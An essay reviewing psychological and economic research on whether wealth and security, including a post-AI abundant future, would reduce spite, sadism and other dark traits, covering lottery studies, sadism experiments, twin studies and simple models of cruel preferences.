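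Countries with more infectious disease had lower Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which suggests that not all hardship makes people more malevolent. The researchers suggest that people who face epidemics depend on strict norms and close-knit groups, where manipulative people do badly. Narcissism was higher in countries where boys and men had outnumbered girls and women. The researchers attribute this to competition for mates, which greater wealth wouldn't remove.

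Some of these findings may be due to chance. The study considered six kinds of condition, including natural disasters, life expectancy and inequality, across three periods and three traits. That allows 54 comparisons, and if no real relation existed, two or three would probably still pass the usual test of statistical significance. Neighbouring countries also resemble each other, so 48 countries provide less evidence than 48 unrelated cases would. The researchers used models that allow for influence between neighbours, but these can't make up for the small number of countries.

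Other surveys suggest that prosperity affects different dark traits differently. Macy Miscikowski and colleagues studied more than 45,000 people in 53 countries and found higher narcissism in countries with higher national income, according to Dolan's 2026 article. The pattern is loose, since Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and the United Kingdom were among the five lowest-scoring countries. In an earlier study by Neumann's team of more than 33,000 people in 58 nations, Western Europe scored highest for callousness and lack of guilt. Regions where many mothers and infants died scored higher on manipulation and on aggressive, rule-breaking behaviour. Perhaps hardship teaches people to cheat and fight without making them care less about others.

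Research on upbringing is similarly divided. In 2016 work described by BBC Science Focus, Jonason and colleagues linked psychopathy with harsh childhoods, Machiavellianism with privileged but unstable ones, and narcissism with good economic conditions. If these links are causal, abundance could produce fewer psychopaths but more narcissists. That would not be a clear improvement, because Baumeister attributes a lot of violence to people whose high opinion of themselves is threatened.

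### Giving money to adults

Comparisons of rich and poor people within one country also leave the cause uncertain. Poor people commit more crime on average, and Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Poor People Commit More Crime?* (2023) gives two kinds of explanation. Lack of money might lead people to crime, or something else, such as low conscientiousness, might make the same people both poor and criminal. Giving people money should reduce crime only if the first explanation is right. Lotteries can help test this because they give people money at random.

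Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023), in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, linked 280,783 adult players in four Swedish lotteries to the national register of convictions. People who play may differ from people who don't, and those who buy more tickets win more often, so the researchers compared only players whose prizes differed by luck. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets. They published their analysis plan before linking the lottery and crime records, which limited their freedom to pick a method that gave a striking result.

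Some winners received a lump sum. Others received between 10,000 and 50,000 kronor a month for 10 to 50 years, which resembles the guaranteed income a very rich society might offer everyone.

The money did not reduce crime. For each million kronor (about $150,000), the risk of a conviction within seven years rose by 0.28 percentage points, from a base of about 2.7 per cent, though a rise of that size could easily be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, excludes any fall larger than 0.16 points. Swedish men in the poorest tenth are five times as likely to be convicted over five years as men in the richest tenth. After converting the prizes into lasting income, Cesarini and colleagues ruled out an effect one fifth as large as the ordinary relation between income and crime would suggest.

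Earlier studies of Swedish lottery winners found that they spent the money slowly, worked slightly less and were still more satisfied with their finances ten years later, so they do not appear to have wasted it. Economic theory doesn't clearly predict that wealth reduces crime either. Richer people have less need to steal and more to lose by going to prison, but they may also be more willing to take risks, and they can afford illegal drugs. The researchers found no clear difference between types of offence.

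The lottery study is weak evidence about what ending poverty would do, because most of the players were not destitute and Sweden already had an extensive welfare state. It is better evidence about what abundance would add for people who are already fairly secure. Convictions are also a narrow measure of malevolence, since a man can torment his wife or his employees for years without going to court. Finally, a lottery makes one person rich without changing the people around him. If people become callous because they see others cheat, a winner who still has the same neighbours and the same boss has no reason to change. A whole country growing rich might therefore have an effect that a lottery study could not detect.

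Money seems to reduce some crime among people who badly need it. Cesarini and colleagues cite studies in which income support for former prisoners and other disadvantaged groups reduced crime, especially crime for financial gain. They also cite research showing that crimes for money rise towards the end of the welfare payment period, when people run short, while drug crime and domestic violence are higher when the money arrives. This pattern is consistent with Baumeister's distinction between material gain and other roots of cruelty.

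### Giving money to parents

Money might have more effect on people who are still growing up. Cesarini and colleagues also followed 100,953 children of lottery players, all under 18 or not yet born at the time of the draw. They estimate that a million kronor for the parents had almost no effect on the children's risk of conviction, but this estimate is much less precise than the one for adults. The true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 12.9 per cent to a rise of 14.6 per cent.

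A natural experiment in the United States gave a more hopeful result. The Great Smoky Mountains Study, led by the epidemiologist Jane Costello, was already tracking children's mental health in western North Carolina when the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino and began sharing the profits among its members. Families received the payments whatever their income or behaviour, while neighbouring families outside the tribe received nothing. In 2010, Randall Akee and colleagues used this difference to estimate how extra income affects children. According to a summary by Cesarini and colleagues, more income for parents led to much less juvenile crime.

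The casino study provides weaker evidence of causation than the lottery study because the payments were not assigned at random. Akee's team had to compare Cherokee children with other children, and younger children with older ones whose families had received the payments for less of their childhood. The casino also brought jobs to the area, and a parent's steady job could affect a teenager in ways that the payments would not.

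Even so, both results could be right. Many of the Cherokee families were poor, in a country with a weaker safety net than Sweden's, so the money may have relieved hardships that few Swedish players had. Cesarini and colleagues similarly warn that their sample is less informative about programmes for disadvantaged groups. They also cite two studies that compared siblings who grew up when their family's income was different, and neither found any effect on crime. Evidence from American housing vouchers is mixed.

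These studies also do not show whether the children became less malevolent or only behaved better. A teenager may stop shoplifting because he has come to care about the shopkeeper, but he may also stop because his parents can now buy him shoes or are home in the evening to notice where he is.

### From an orphanage to a family

One experiment did measure something close to malevolence. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 with children in Romanian institutions, where a few staff looked after large groups. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from six institutions and drew names from a hat to decide which half would live with foster families the researchers had found and trained. The others stayed where they were. The researchers also recruited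 72 children of the same age who had always lived with their own families.

Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues later compared the groups on callous-unemotional traits, meaning a lack of guilt and empathy. They reported in 2015 that foster care had reduced these traits in boys.

Names drawn from a hat decided which children got a family, so the boys' earlier temperament is unlikely to explain the difference. But the sample was small, with only 136 children, and only some of them were boys. Looking at boys and girls separately also gives researchers two chances to find an effect, so the finding deserves some caution.

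But the trial may understate what a family can do, because the researchers did not stop children in the comparison group from leaving the institutions later, and many did. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12 the children had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in an institution. Some of the comparison group had therefore received much of the treatment. Benefits also lasted into adolescence for at least one related problem. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the foster-care group was less irritable at 16, though being quick to lose one's temper is different from being cold.

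*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) describes research that divides callous children into two kinds. Some seem to have been less emotionally responsive from the start, partly for genetic reasons. Others feel strongly but have learned to suppress their feelings after abuse, neglect or violence, and they tend to be more anxious and depressed. Safety in childhood should prevent much of the second kind of callousness, but there is less reason to expect it to prevent the first. Still, warm parenting is associated with lower callousness in general. Pasalich and colleagues stress that callousness in children can change and does not always lead to psychopathy in adulthood.

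### Does early security matter more than adult wealth?

Good conditions may make people less malevolent if they come early enough. The foster children moved as infants and toddlers, and the boys among them turned out less callous, while the Swedish lottery players won as adults and committed no less crime. The stronger relation among Zettler's younger respondents also fits this pattern. Jonason thinks personality is largely set by about age 10, in which case wealth gained in adulthood would come too late to change it much.

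These studies also differed in ways other than age. The foster children received a family, while the lottery players received money. The orphans had suffered neglect more severe than most Swedes experience, and researchers measured empathy in the orphans but criminal records in the lottery players. Young children whose parents won the Swedish lotteries did not clearly benefit, so early help may not be enough if the family is already secure. To find out whether timing matters, researchers would have to give similar people the same help at different ages and measure the same traits in all of them.

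Another explanation fits the results at least as well. Severe deprivation may damage people, so relieving it helps, while extra wealth beyond a secure minimum does little. On this account, poor families in North Carolina and neglected toddlers in Bucharest gained because they had been badly off, unlike the Swedes, who gained nothing. If the world first brought every child up to the level of an ordinary Swedish childhood and then made everyone ten times richer, most of the improvement in character would come from the first step, and the second might add almost none.

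Money can pay for only part of that first step. A rich government can close its orphanages, train foster parents and give exhausted mothers time off. But it can't make a cold parent affectionate, and rich parents also neglect and beat their children. Callous children can also drive away the carers they need. Pasalich and colleagues note that behaviour problems and stress on carers contribute to the breakdown of foster placements, after which the child has to start again with strangers. So if early care is what matters, the effect of abundance on malevolence will depend on how much of the new wealth and free time is spent on small children.

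### Did anyone measure spite or sadism?

Most of these studies measured neither spite nor sadism. The Dirty Dozen scale leaves out both. The Bucharest trial measured callousness, but a callous boy may be indifferent to other people's pain without wanting to cause it. The casino and lottery studies measured crime among young people and adults, most of which has little to do with enjoying pain. Even a conviction for assault does not show whether the attacker wanted money, respect or the victim's suffering.

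Zettler's questionnaire comes closest to measuring spite and sadism. Its statement about taking a punch describes spite almost by definition, and a sadist who answered honestly would disagree with another item, "I cannot imagine how being mean to others could ever be exciting". But the published comparison uses the total score, which also includes statements about distrust, revenge and selfishness. People in a well-run country could score lower overall because they feel less need to protect themselves, yet be just as likely as anyone else to find cruelty exciting.

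The researchers have made their data available, so someone could check whether agreement with the few statements about spite and sadism varies with poverty and violence as much as agreement with the rest does. If it does, that would be the first large piece of evidence for the circumstances view that concerns cruelty for its own sake, though it would still be only a correlation. If Danes and Indonesians differ on whether to trust people but hardly at all on whether hurting them is exciting, the survey would instead suggest that better conditions reduce defensive selfishness but leave sadism mostly unchanged.

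## Would people who have everything still want to hurt others?

Some people would probably still want to hurt others even if they were rich and safe, because they enjoy it. Psychologists have watched ordinary students make an effort to cause suffering that brought them no money, protection or rank. The apparent victims were insects and strangers in another room, so these experiments are a poor guide to how much serious cruelty a rich world would contain. The amount depends largely on whether the desire to be cruel can be satisfied, as hunger can, or whether people would indulge it more as they got richer.

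### Killing bugs and working to hurt a stranger

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, offered 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three pill bugs, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop each bug into the grinder and force down the cover. They heard a crunch, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

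Nineteen students chose to kill bugs, and another nineteen chose to help kill them. Each increase of one standard deviation in a student's sadism score roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill, after adjusting for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Being less easily disgusted doesn't explain this, because sadism scores were unrelated to how easily students felt disgust. But the result is fragile, because it depended on also adjusting for sex and fear of bugs. Without those two adjustments, chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about one time in ten.

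Buckels and colleagues left pleasant jobs off the list because they expected most people to choose one if they could, as rich people usually can. A student who would rather grind up a bug than put his hand in ice water might never think of killing bugs if he had money and a free afternoon. But the highly sadistic students who killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who chose another job, so some of them probably didn't choose killing only because the other jobs seemed worse.

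The same researchers ran the noise-blast game, in which sadists were willing to do a boring task for the chance to hurt someone. The 39 students in that part of the experiment had to count letters in a page of nonsense text before each blast. Their supposed opponent never chose to blast them, so they had nothing to avenge. The more sadistic students did the counting more often (a correlation of 0.40), but the link was only marginally significant (p = 0.08) when the researchers controlled for the other dark traits. The evidence that only sadists will work to hurt an innocent person is therefore weak.

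It may also separate sadism from callousness too sharply. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* describes later research in which people with psychopathic traits, especially coldheartedness, were the most likely to enjoy causing harm. If coldheartedness makes cruelty enjoyable, perhaps by removing the pity that would spoil it, then the kind of early care that made Romanian boys less callous might also prevent some sadism, though the Bucharest trial didn't test this.

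Mild sadism doesn't seem to be very rare. The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* reports a rate of about 7 per cent in student samples and notes that the true rate may be higher, since people are reluctant to admit to sadism. But that figure includes people who would never injure anyone, and the number who would spend a lot of money on cruelty must be much smaller.

### Pleasure during the act and a worse mood afterwards

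In *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (2019), Chester, DeWall and Enjaian asked people how they felt when they hurt someone. Across eight studies with 2,255 participants, more sadistic people were more aggressive and enjoyed it more. They attacked innocent people as well as people who had provoked them. Chester explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that some participants chose how loud a noise to play into another person's headphones, while others decided how much hot sauce to give someone who hated spicy food.

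In one of the studies, the researchers told half the participants that their noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only a little annoying. Sadistic people enjoyed themselves more than non-sadists when they believed the victim had suffered, but less when they believed the noise had done no real harm. They seem to have wanted the suffering itself, not just loud noises and a feeling of control.

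The pleasure didn't last, and soon after the act sadistic people reported more sadness and anger. Chester compares sadism to heavy drinking, where people treat a hangover with another drink, and suggests that sadists may likewise look for another victim to relieve their bad mood. With plenty of time to reflect, they might instead notice the pattern and stop. The researchers asked about mood only shortly after the act, so their results don't show which happens. If Chester is right, money would make the cycle easier to keep up.

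### Comfort without enough to do

Wealth might also increase cruelty by leaving people bored. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2020) reports nine studies of whether bored people are more sadistic. Young (2022) describes one of them, a laboratory experiment, in detail in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*. In it, 129 people handed in their phones and sat alone in a cubicle for twenty minutes, watching either a deliberately dull film of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps. Each person had a coffee grinder and three maggots with names, and could shred the maggots if they wanted to. This grinder was harmless too. Thirteen people tried to shred maggots, and twelve of them had been watching the waterfall.

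In one experiment, if the bored group and the comparison group were about the same size, nearly a fifth of the bored people tried to kill a maggot, compared with fewer than one in fifty of the others. In later online experiments, participants watched a boring or interesting video and could change another person's pay. When they could raise or cut the pay, boredom led only the more sadistic people to make more cuts. When they could only cut it, boredom increased cuts even among people with the lowest sadism scores.

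This suggests that ordinary people turn to cruelty out of boredom mainly when they have nothing else to do, which should be rare in a rich society. It also suggests that sadistic people may choose cruelty over other pastimes, so having more pastimes might not make them less cruel.

Pfattheicher later took part in a larger test that weakened the evidence that boredom makes people want to hurt others. Müller-Boysen, Pirla and Pfattheicher (2025), in *On the relation between boredom and social behavior*, pointed out that the earlier experiments gave bored people no way to occupy themselves that didn't affect someone else, so what looked like an urge to hurt might have been an urge to do *anything*. They recruited 3,568 people for a registered report, a type of study in which a journal reviews the plan before it knows the results. Participants received some money and watched a video. Depending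 on their group, they could pay to help another person, harm another person or do something that affected nobody else.

Müller-Boysen's team found that boredom had no clear overall effect on how often people paid to harm someone, and that people high in the dark factor, D, did not react to boredom differently than others did. The team measured D rather than sadism, so boredom might still affect sadists in particular. Having to pay may also have deterred people who would have done harm for free, though bored people who will not pay a small sum to hurt a stranger pose little threat.

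Surveys link boredom and cruelty in daily life. Pfattheicher's team found the link among soldiers, internet users and parents looking after children. *I enjoy hurting my classmates* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.36 among schoolchildren. But these surveys can't show that boredom causes cruelty. An impulsive child may be both easily bored and quick to hit people, and a bully may be bored because nobody wants to play with him.

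It is also unclear whether abundance would make people more bored. *Fast forward to boredom* cites surveys in which boredom rose among young people between 2008 and 2020, even as life became more convenient. Many other things changed in those years, including how people used their phones. Two statements from the boredom questionnaire, which Young quotes, show why the effect could go either way. One is about having to do monotonous and repetitive things, which machines could do instead. The other is about being at "loose ends", which could become more common once machines do that work.

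### Trolls and spoilers of games

Online trolls upset strangers for amusement, usually without gaining money or facing any threat from their victims. Buckels (2014), in *Trolls just want to have fun*, expected trolling to be more closely tied to sadism than to the other dark traits. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* includes trolling among the aggressive acts that everyday sadists enjoy.

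Online games offer an even clearer example of harm without need. In many of them, a player can engage in "griefing", such as killing his own teammates or following a beginner around and killing him each time he comes back to life. A griefer may be hurting his own chances of winning, and he has a computer and free time to play.

Griefing shows that people can be cruel without wanting anything material from their victims. But a griefer may be lonely, or have a boss who humiliates him every day, and he might stop if his life improved. Much abuse in games is also rage at a teammate for losing the match, which is closer to threatened pride than to sadism.

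Some trolls may want attention more than they want their victims to suffer. Researchers could test this with the method from the migraine experiment. A sadistic troll should be disappointed to hear that his victim had laughed and gone to bed, while one who wanted an audience might not mind as long as other people had been watching.

Anonymity makes these cases harder to interpret. People in the joy-of-destruction game destroyed far more money when they could hide what they had done, and trolls can usually hide. Online harassment may therefore come from wishes that many people already have but normally keep in check, so it doesn't show that comfort creates them. The amount of abuse also doesn't show how many people are cruel, because one persistent troll can upset thousands of strangers in a year.

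### Rulers who had everything

An absolute ruler seems to offer a better test, since he already has the wealth that abundance might give everyone. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus quotes an interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky said he saw no reason to assume that a head of state with bad values would become nice after becoming rich or powerful, and that uploading the ruler's mind to a computer would not make that assumption any safer.

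Historical examples partly support him. Stalin was in his seventies and had ruled the Soviet Union for about 25 years when, in the winter of 1952–53, he had Kremlin doctors arrested and beaten on suspicion of plotting to kill their patients. Saddam Hussein's elder son, Uday, grew up rich and was put in charge of Iraqi sport. Athletes later said he had them imprisoned and beaten for losing. According to the historian Suetonius, the Roman emperor Caligula told executioners to kill with many small wounds so that the victim would feel himself dying.

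Caligula and Stalin were rich, but they weren't safe. Caligula's own guards murdered him after less than four years in power. His childhood wasn't safe either, since his mother and two of his brothers died in exile or prison after the emperor Tiberius turned against them. Stalin may really have believed that the doctors he accused were plotting, and he had given many people a reason to plot. A dictator who can't retire without risking prison or death has never had the combination of wealth and safety that abundance might offer.

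It is also hard to tell whether a ruler enjoys other people's suffering. Uday Hussein may have had footballers beaten because their defeat embarrassed him, or because he thought beatings would make them play better. Suetonius wrote his account of Caligula about eighty years after the emperor's death, when there was little to gain from defending him.

Cruel rulers are a biased sample of rich people. Many of them, Stalin included, won power by being ruthless, so they were dangerous before they were secure. People also remember cruel rulers and forget harmless ones. Most importantly, despots have impunity, which rich citizens of countries with working courts lack.

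The historical cases are still enough to refute the claim that wealth and power *always* make a cruel person kind. They can't show how often cruel people become kind after gaining both, or whether this would happen more often to someone who had been safe since childhood. Karnofsky's point holds despite these doubts because he claims only that nobody should count on bad rulers improving.

### What more money does to a cruel motive

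Even if wealth leaves a person's motives unchanged, it can change their behaviour a great deal, because they can afford to act on wishes they used to neglect.

Suppose a man spends c on himself and h on hurting people, and his satisfaction is ln(c) + 0.01h, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit he spends on himself adds about 1/c to his satisfaction, which shrinks as c grows, while each extra unit he spends on harm always adds 0.01. He therefore spends only on himself until c reaches 100, where the two gains are equal, and spends everything beyond that on harm.

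Now suppose he also gets tired of cruelty, and his satisfaction is ln(c) + 0.01 ln(1 + h). He again starts spending on harm when his wealth reaches 100, but after that he spends only about 1 per cent of his wealth on it. A third man might enjoy harm as much as the first does until he has spent 50 on it, and then want no more.

| Wealth | Never tires of harm | Gradually tires of harm | Wants no more after 50 |
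|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 8.9 (0.9%) | 50 (5%) |
| 1,000,000 | 999,900 (99.99%) | 9,900 (0.99%) | 50 (0.005%) |

At a wealth of 80, all three men behave like someone with no cruel wishes. At 140, the man who never tires and the man with a limit both spend 40 on harm, so an observer still could not tell them apart. This is a serious problem for any forecast, because how people spend money today may not reveal which kind of motive they have.

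Even the man who gradually tires of harm spends about 1,100 times as much on it when his wealth is a million as when it is a thousand. The share he spends on harm stays near 1 per cent, but his victims would care about the amount. Only the man with a fixed limit does no more harm as he grows richer.

Making cruelty more expensive would not stop the man who never tires of it. If the price of harm doubled, he would start buying it at a wealth of 200 instead of 100, but he would still spend everything above that on it. A law that only fines him would have the same effect as a higher price. Imprisoning him, or protecting his victims so well that he can't reach them, would be more effective because he couldn't then buy harm with any amount of money.

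Paying him to stop would be very expensive. At a wealth of 1,000, the harm he buys is worth 9 units of satisfaction to him (0.01 × 900). He would need to consume about 810,000 to get the same satisfaction from ordinary spending. The man who gradually tires of harm would give it up for about 14. Althaus similarly thinks altruists could pay purely selfish people to use methods that cause less suffering, but would find it much harder to make deals with people who value suffering itself.

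The result would change if the man who never tires of harm also enjoyed helping people and never tired of that either. Suppose he gets 0.02 from each unit he spends on helping, which is always more than he gets from harm. He then spends 50 on himself, everything else on helping and nothing on harm. If the figures for helping and harm were swapped, he would spend nothing on helping. At very high levels of wealth, a small difference between two such motives could decide where almost all the money goes.

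Many sadists probably tire of cruelty eventually. A person who enjoys watching pain can watch for only so many hours a day, so buying a thousand times as much suffering would not give him a thousand times as much enjoyment. Someone who wants suffering to exist whether or not he sees it has no such limit, and people who think their enemies deserve to suffer may be like this. Technology could also weaken the limit for sadists, for instance by letting them live for thousands of years or make copies of themselves to watch more.

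### Would abundance leave only altruistic wants?

The optimistic argument is that people soon run out of things to buy for themselves, while there is nearly always someone else to help. As they get richer, even a weak wish to do good should come to take up most of their spending. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that a very rich society would spend most of its resources on whichever wants fade most slowly, but they don't think those wants have to be altruistic.

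A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years. He might want ever more shrines to himself, or bigger works of art than his rival's. He might also devote everything to an ideology. In a shorter post about the essay, Will MacAskill gives the example of someone who collects galaxies "like stamps".

MacAskill and Moorhouse add some evidence about billionaires, who together own about $16 trillion. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, that wealth would earn $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income, which is modest for people who could never spend the rest on themselves. This evidence is not conclusive, because some may plan to give their money away later, and many still want to build companies with it.

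The figures are also somewhat reassuring about cruelty. If great wealth often brought out a hidden desire to hurt people, we might expect to see it in billionaires, but most of them appear to use their surplus to make more money. However, they live under laws and in public view, and figures about philanthropy would not reveal a few secret crimes. They could also be far poorer than the people making decisions after transformative AI, who MacAskill and Moorhouse think could be millions or billions of times richer than anyone is now.

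MacAskill and Moorhouse's objection removes a reason to be confident that cruel desires would fade, but it doesn't show that they would last. Althaus expects ordinary selfishness to cause relatively little suffering in a rich future, because he thinks most people care at least somewhat about others and could more easily act on that concern when it requires less sacrifice. He worries much more about the minority who see other people's suffering as a benefit.

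Abundance could also lead people to harm others without taking pleasure in it. In his post, MacAskill warns that some groups might demand more resources by threatening to create things that others find terrible. Paying sadists to stop could make this worse, since it would reward people for claiming to be sadists.

### Harmless substitutes

A rich society could offer sadists simulated victims who feel nothing as an alternative to real ones. Some people already seem to choose something similar. In the first experiment of *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games and do they emotionally benefit from playing those games?*, more sadistic people liked a violent game more, but did not like non-violent games more. This held after the researchers controlled for general aggressiveness and the other dark traits. A second measure, based on what people did rather than what they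 said, gave weaker support, because sadism no longer predicted interest in the violent game once the researchers controlled for the same traits.

Chester's migraine experiment seems to point the other way, but the two results may be compatible. If sadists lose their pleasure when they learn that nobody was hurt, a victim who cannot feel should give them no pleasure. But Chester's participants thought they were blasting a real person, and half of them learned only afterwards that the blasts hadn't hurt anyone. A player knows from the start that the monster isn't real and can enjoy the pretence anyway, as people enjoy a horror film without believing in the ghost.

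A substitute can replace real cruelty even if it is less satisfying. Suppose a simulated victim gives a man 80 per cent of the pleasure of a real one at half the price. Even if he never tires of cruelty, he gets more pleasure for his money from the simulation and should spend everything on that. Laws that make real cruelty difficult would increase the simulation's advantage. He might still waste a fortune on simulated torture, but he would not be hurting anyone.

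Simulations are less likely to help people who insist on a real victim. Someone could try to deceive them, but a suspicious sadist with an expert adviser might soon discover the trick, and a society that relied on such deception would then be in trouble. Making the victims more lifelike wouldn't help if they began to suffer, because the simulation would then cause a form of the harm it was meant to prevent.

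Acting out cruelty in a simulation is unlikely to make a sadist gentler. ISRA's *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?* says later research has "sunk" Freud's model of aggression as a pressure that builds up and needs release. Simulations might keep a sadist occupied, as non-alcoholic beer may satisfy someone who mainly likes the taste, but he would probably need to keep using them.

Artificial victims that feel no pain would also not satisfy a man who wants one particular person to suffer. If he hates his former wife, a perfect copy of her may only remind him that the real woman is living happily.

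## How much of malevolence is a stable disposition?

A rich society would have less need for simulated victims if few of its members were sadists, which depends partly on how lasting the traits behind cruelty are. Psychologists retest the same people years later to see how much they change, and compare twins to estimate how much genes contribute. Stable scores and strong genetic influence both seem to suggest that malevolence is a stable disposition, but malevolence could still fall substantially, since everyone could become kinder while the differences between people remained.

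### How a twin study reaches its figure

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason.

The usual calculation splits the differences between people into three shares. A is the genetic share, or heritability. C is the shared environment, meaning whatever else makes children in the same home alike. E is everything else, including friends, illness, luck and measurement error. Identical twins' scores should correlate at A + C, and fraternal twins' scores at ½A + C. The gap between the two correlations is ½A, so doubling it gives A. If identical twins correlate at 0.7 and fraternal twins at 0.4, then A is 0.6, C is 0.1 and E is 0.3.

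Researchers studying extreme scores use a variant of this method. Suppose they select very callous children who average 2 standard deviations above the mean. If these children's identical twins average 1.4 above it and their fraternal twins 0.8, the identical twins are 70 per cent as far above the mean as the selected children, and the fraternal twins 40 per cent. Doubling the difference between those percentages, as before, gives 0.6.

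### Callous children and other children who misbehave

The psychologist Essi Viding and her colleagues used this variant in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005). Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of twins at the end of their first school year. The researchers picked out children at least 1.3 standard deviations above average for antisocial behaviour, then separated the 234 who were also that far above average for callous-unemotional traits from the 210 who were not.

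Genes seemed to matter much more in the callous group. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* reports that the heritability of antisocial behaviour was 0.81 among the callous children and 0.30 among the others. The estimates for shared environment were 0.05 and 0.34, respectively. Home life may therefore contribute more to antisocial behaviour in children who feel bad about hurting people than in those who don't.

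The contrast is uncertain. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, running from 0.50 to 1.12 for the callous group and from −0.10 to 0.70 for the others. (A real share can't be negative or exceed 1, but an estimate from a few hundred children can.) If these are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the gap is about two standard errors, which barely passes the normal test of significance. The high figure for callous children is better supported than the contrast, since a later analysis of the same group of twins at age nine gave 0.75.

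Viding (2010) describes these children as insensitive to punishment and poor at recognising distress in other people, which would make both threats and appeals to sympathy less effective. But a high score on callous-unemotional traits can mean several things. In *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits*, Henry, Pingault and colleagues (2015) analysed parents' ratings of 5,092 pairs of 16-year-old twins. They found a general factor, a factor for callous and uncaring behaviour, and another for showing little emotion, so a boy who keeps his feelings to himself can score higher without being dangerous.

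Researchers have also studied the dark traits themselves in twins. PsyPost's *Narcissism runs in the family but not because of parenting* describes a study in which genes accounted for about half of the differences in narcissism, and the shared environment for almost none. Philip Vernon and colleagues studied twins' narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy in 2008, and Althaus and Baumann cite Vernon's work as evidence that many dark traits share genetic influences. *A Behavioral Genetic Study of the Dark Triad of Personality*, by Campbell, Schermer and colleagues, reports that people high in any of these three traits tended to be low in agreeableness. None of these studies singles out sadism or spite, so applying their figures to cruelty for its own sake requires a further assumption.

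### What the figures assume

The calculation assumes identical and fraternal twins are equally likely to have similar experiences. If people treat identical twins more alike, and this makes their characters more alike, the method counts the effect as genetic and doubles it. In the example above, if similar treatment had raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.6 to 0.7, the true heritability would be 0.4, not the calculated 0.6. Raters can cause the same error, for instance when a teacher confuses identical twins or a mother thinks of them as a unit.

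The estimate can also be too low or too high if other assumptions are wrong. If callous people tend to have children with callous partners, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the method underestimates heritability. If some genes have an effect only in particular combinations, the method overestimates the genetic influence that parents pass on to children, because identical twins share the whole combination and fraternal twins often don't.

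Twin studies can also count the effects of bad parenting as genetic. Suppose a baby is hard to comfort because of his genes, his parents become cold towards him, and their coldness makes him callous. An identical twin would probably be treated the same way and become callous too, so a twin study would attribute the callousness to genes. Yet with more help and sleep, the parents might have stayed affectionate and prevented it. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* (Dotterer, Burt and colleagues, 2021), a study of 550 adolescent twins, found that parents with callous, manipulative traits had more callous children and were also harsher and less warm. The children may have inherited their parents' temperament, reacted to the harshness, or both.

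Viding, Price and colleagues (2013), in *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children*, describe a method that avoids the assumptions about twins. It uses DNA from unrelated people to test whether those who are slightly more similar genetically are also more similar in the trait. For personality, this method usually gives estimates well below those from twin studies. Twin studies may exaggerate the role of genes, or the newer method may miss real effects, since it adds up the separate effects of common genetic variants and leaves out rare variants and effects that depend on particular combinations of variants. Althaus and Baumann accept that such separate effects account for only a small part of the variation in personality, and think this would make genetic selection against dark traits difficult.

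### Do people keep their rank?

Personality can be stable even if genes have little to do with it, since a habit learned at ten may last until seventy. In research on the dark factor (D), the common core of dark traits, people's rank order stayed much the same over four years. Moshagen and colleagues report that when someone's specific dark traits did change over that time, a change in D could account for it. This is mildly hopeful, because it suggests that D can change and that the specific traits may change with it.

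A study must run for longer than four years to show whether malevolence lasts for life, because different patterns of change can produce the same four-year correlation. Suppose scores four years apart correlate at 0.8. If people drift steadily, the correlation is multiplied by 0.8 every four years and falls to 0.33 after twenty, so how cruel someone was at 25 would be a poor guide to how cruel he was at 45. If instead 60 per cent of the differences between people are permanent and the rest of the correlation halves every four years, the correlation is still 0.8 after four years but 0.61 after twenty.

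In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020), mothers rated the callousness of 8,958 pairs of twins at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. Genes accounted for 76.5 per cent of the differences in children's initial scores, but only 43.6 per cent of the differences in how those scores changed afterwards. More than half of the differences in change therefore came from something else, which may have included schools or friendships, though the study does not identify the causes.

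### Growing older

Most people seem to become a little less malevolent with age. *Age & Gender Differences in Socially Aversive Personality Traits* reports that average D was lower at older ages among 12,501 people aged 20 to 54. But the study compared different people at each age, so the older ones may have grown up in a gentler period.

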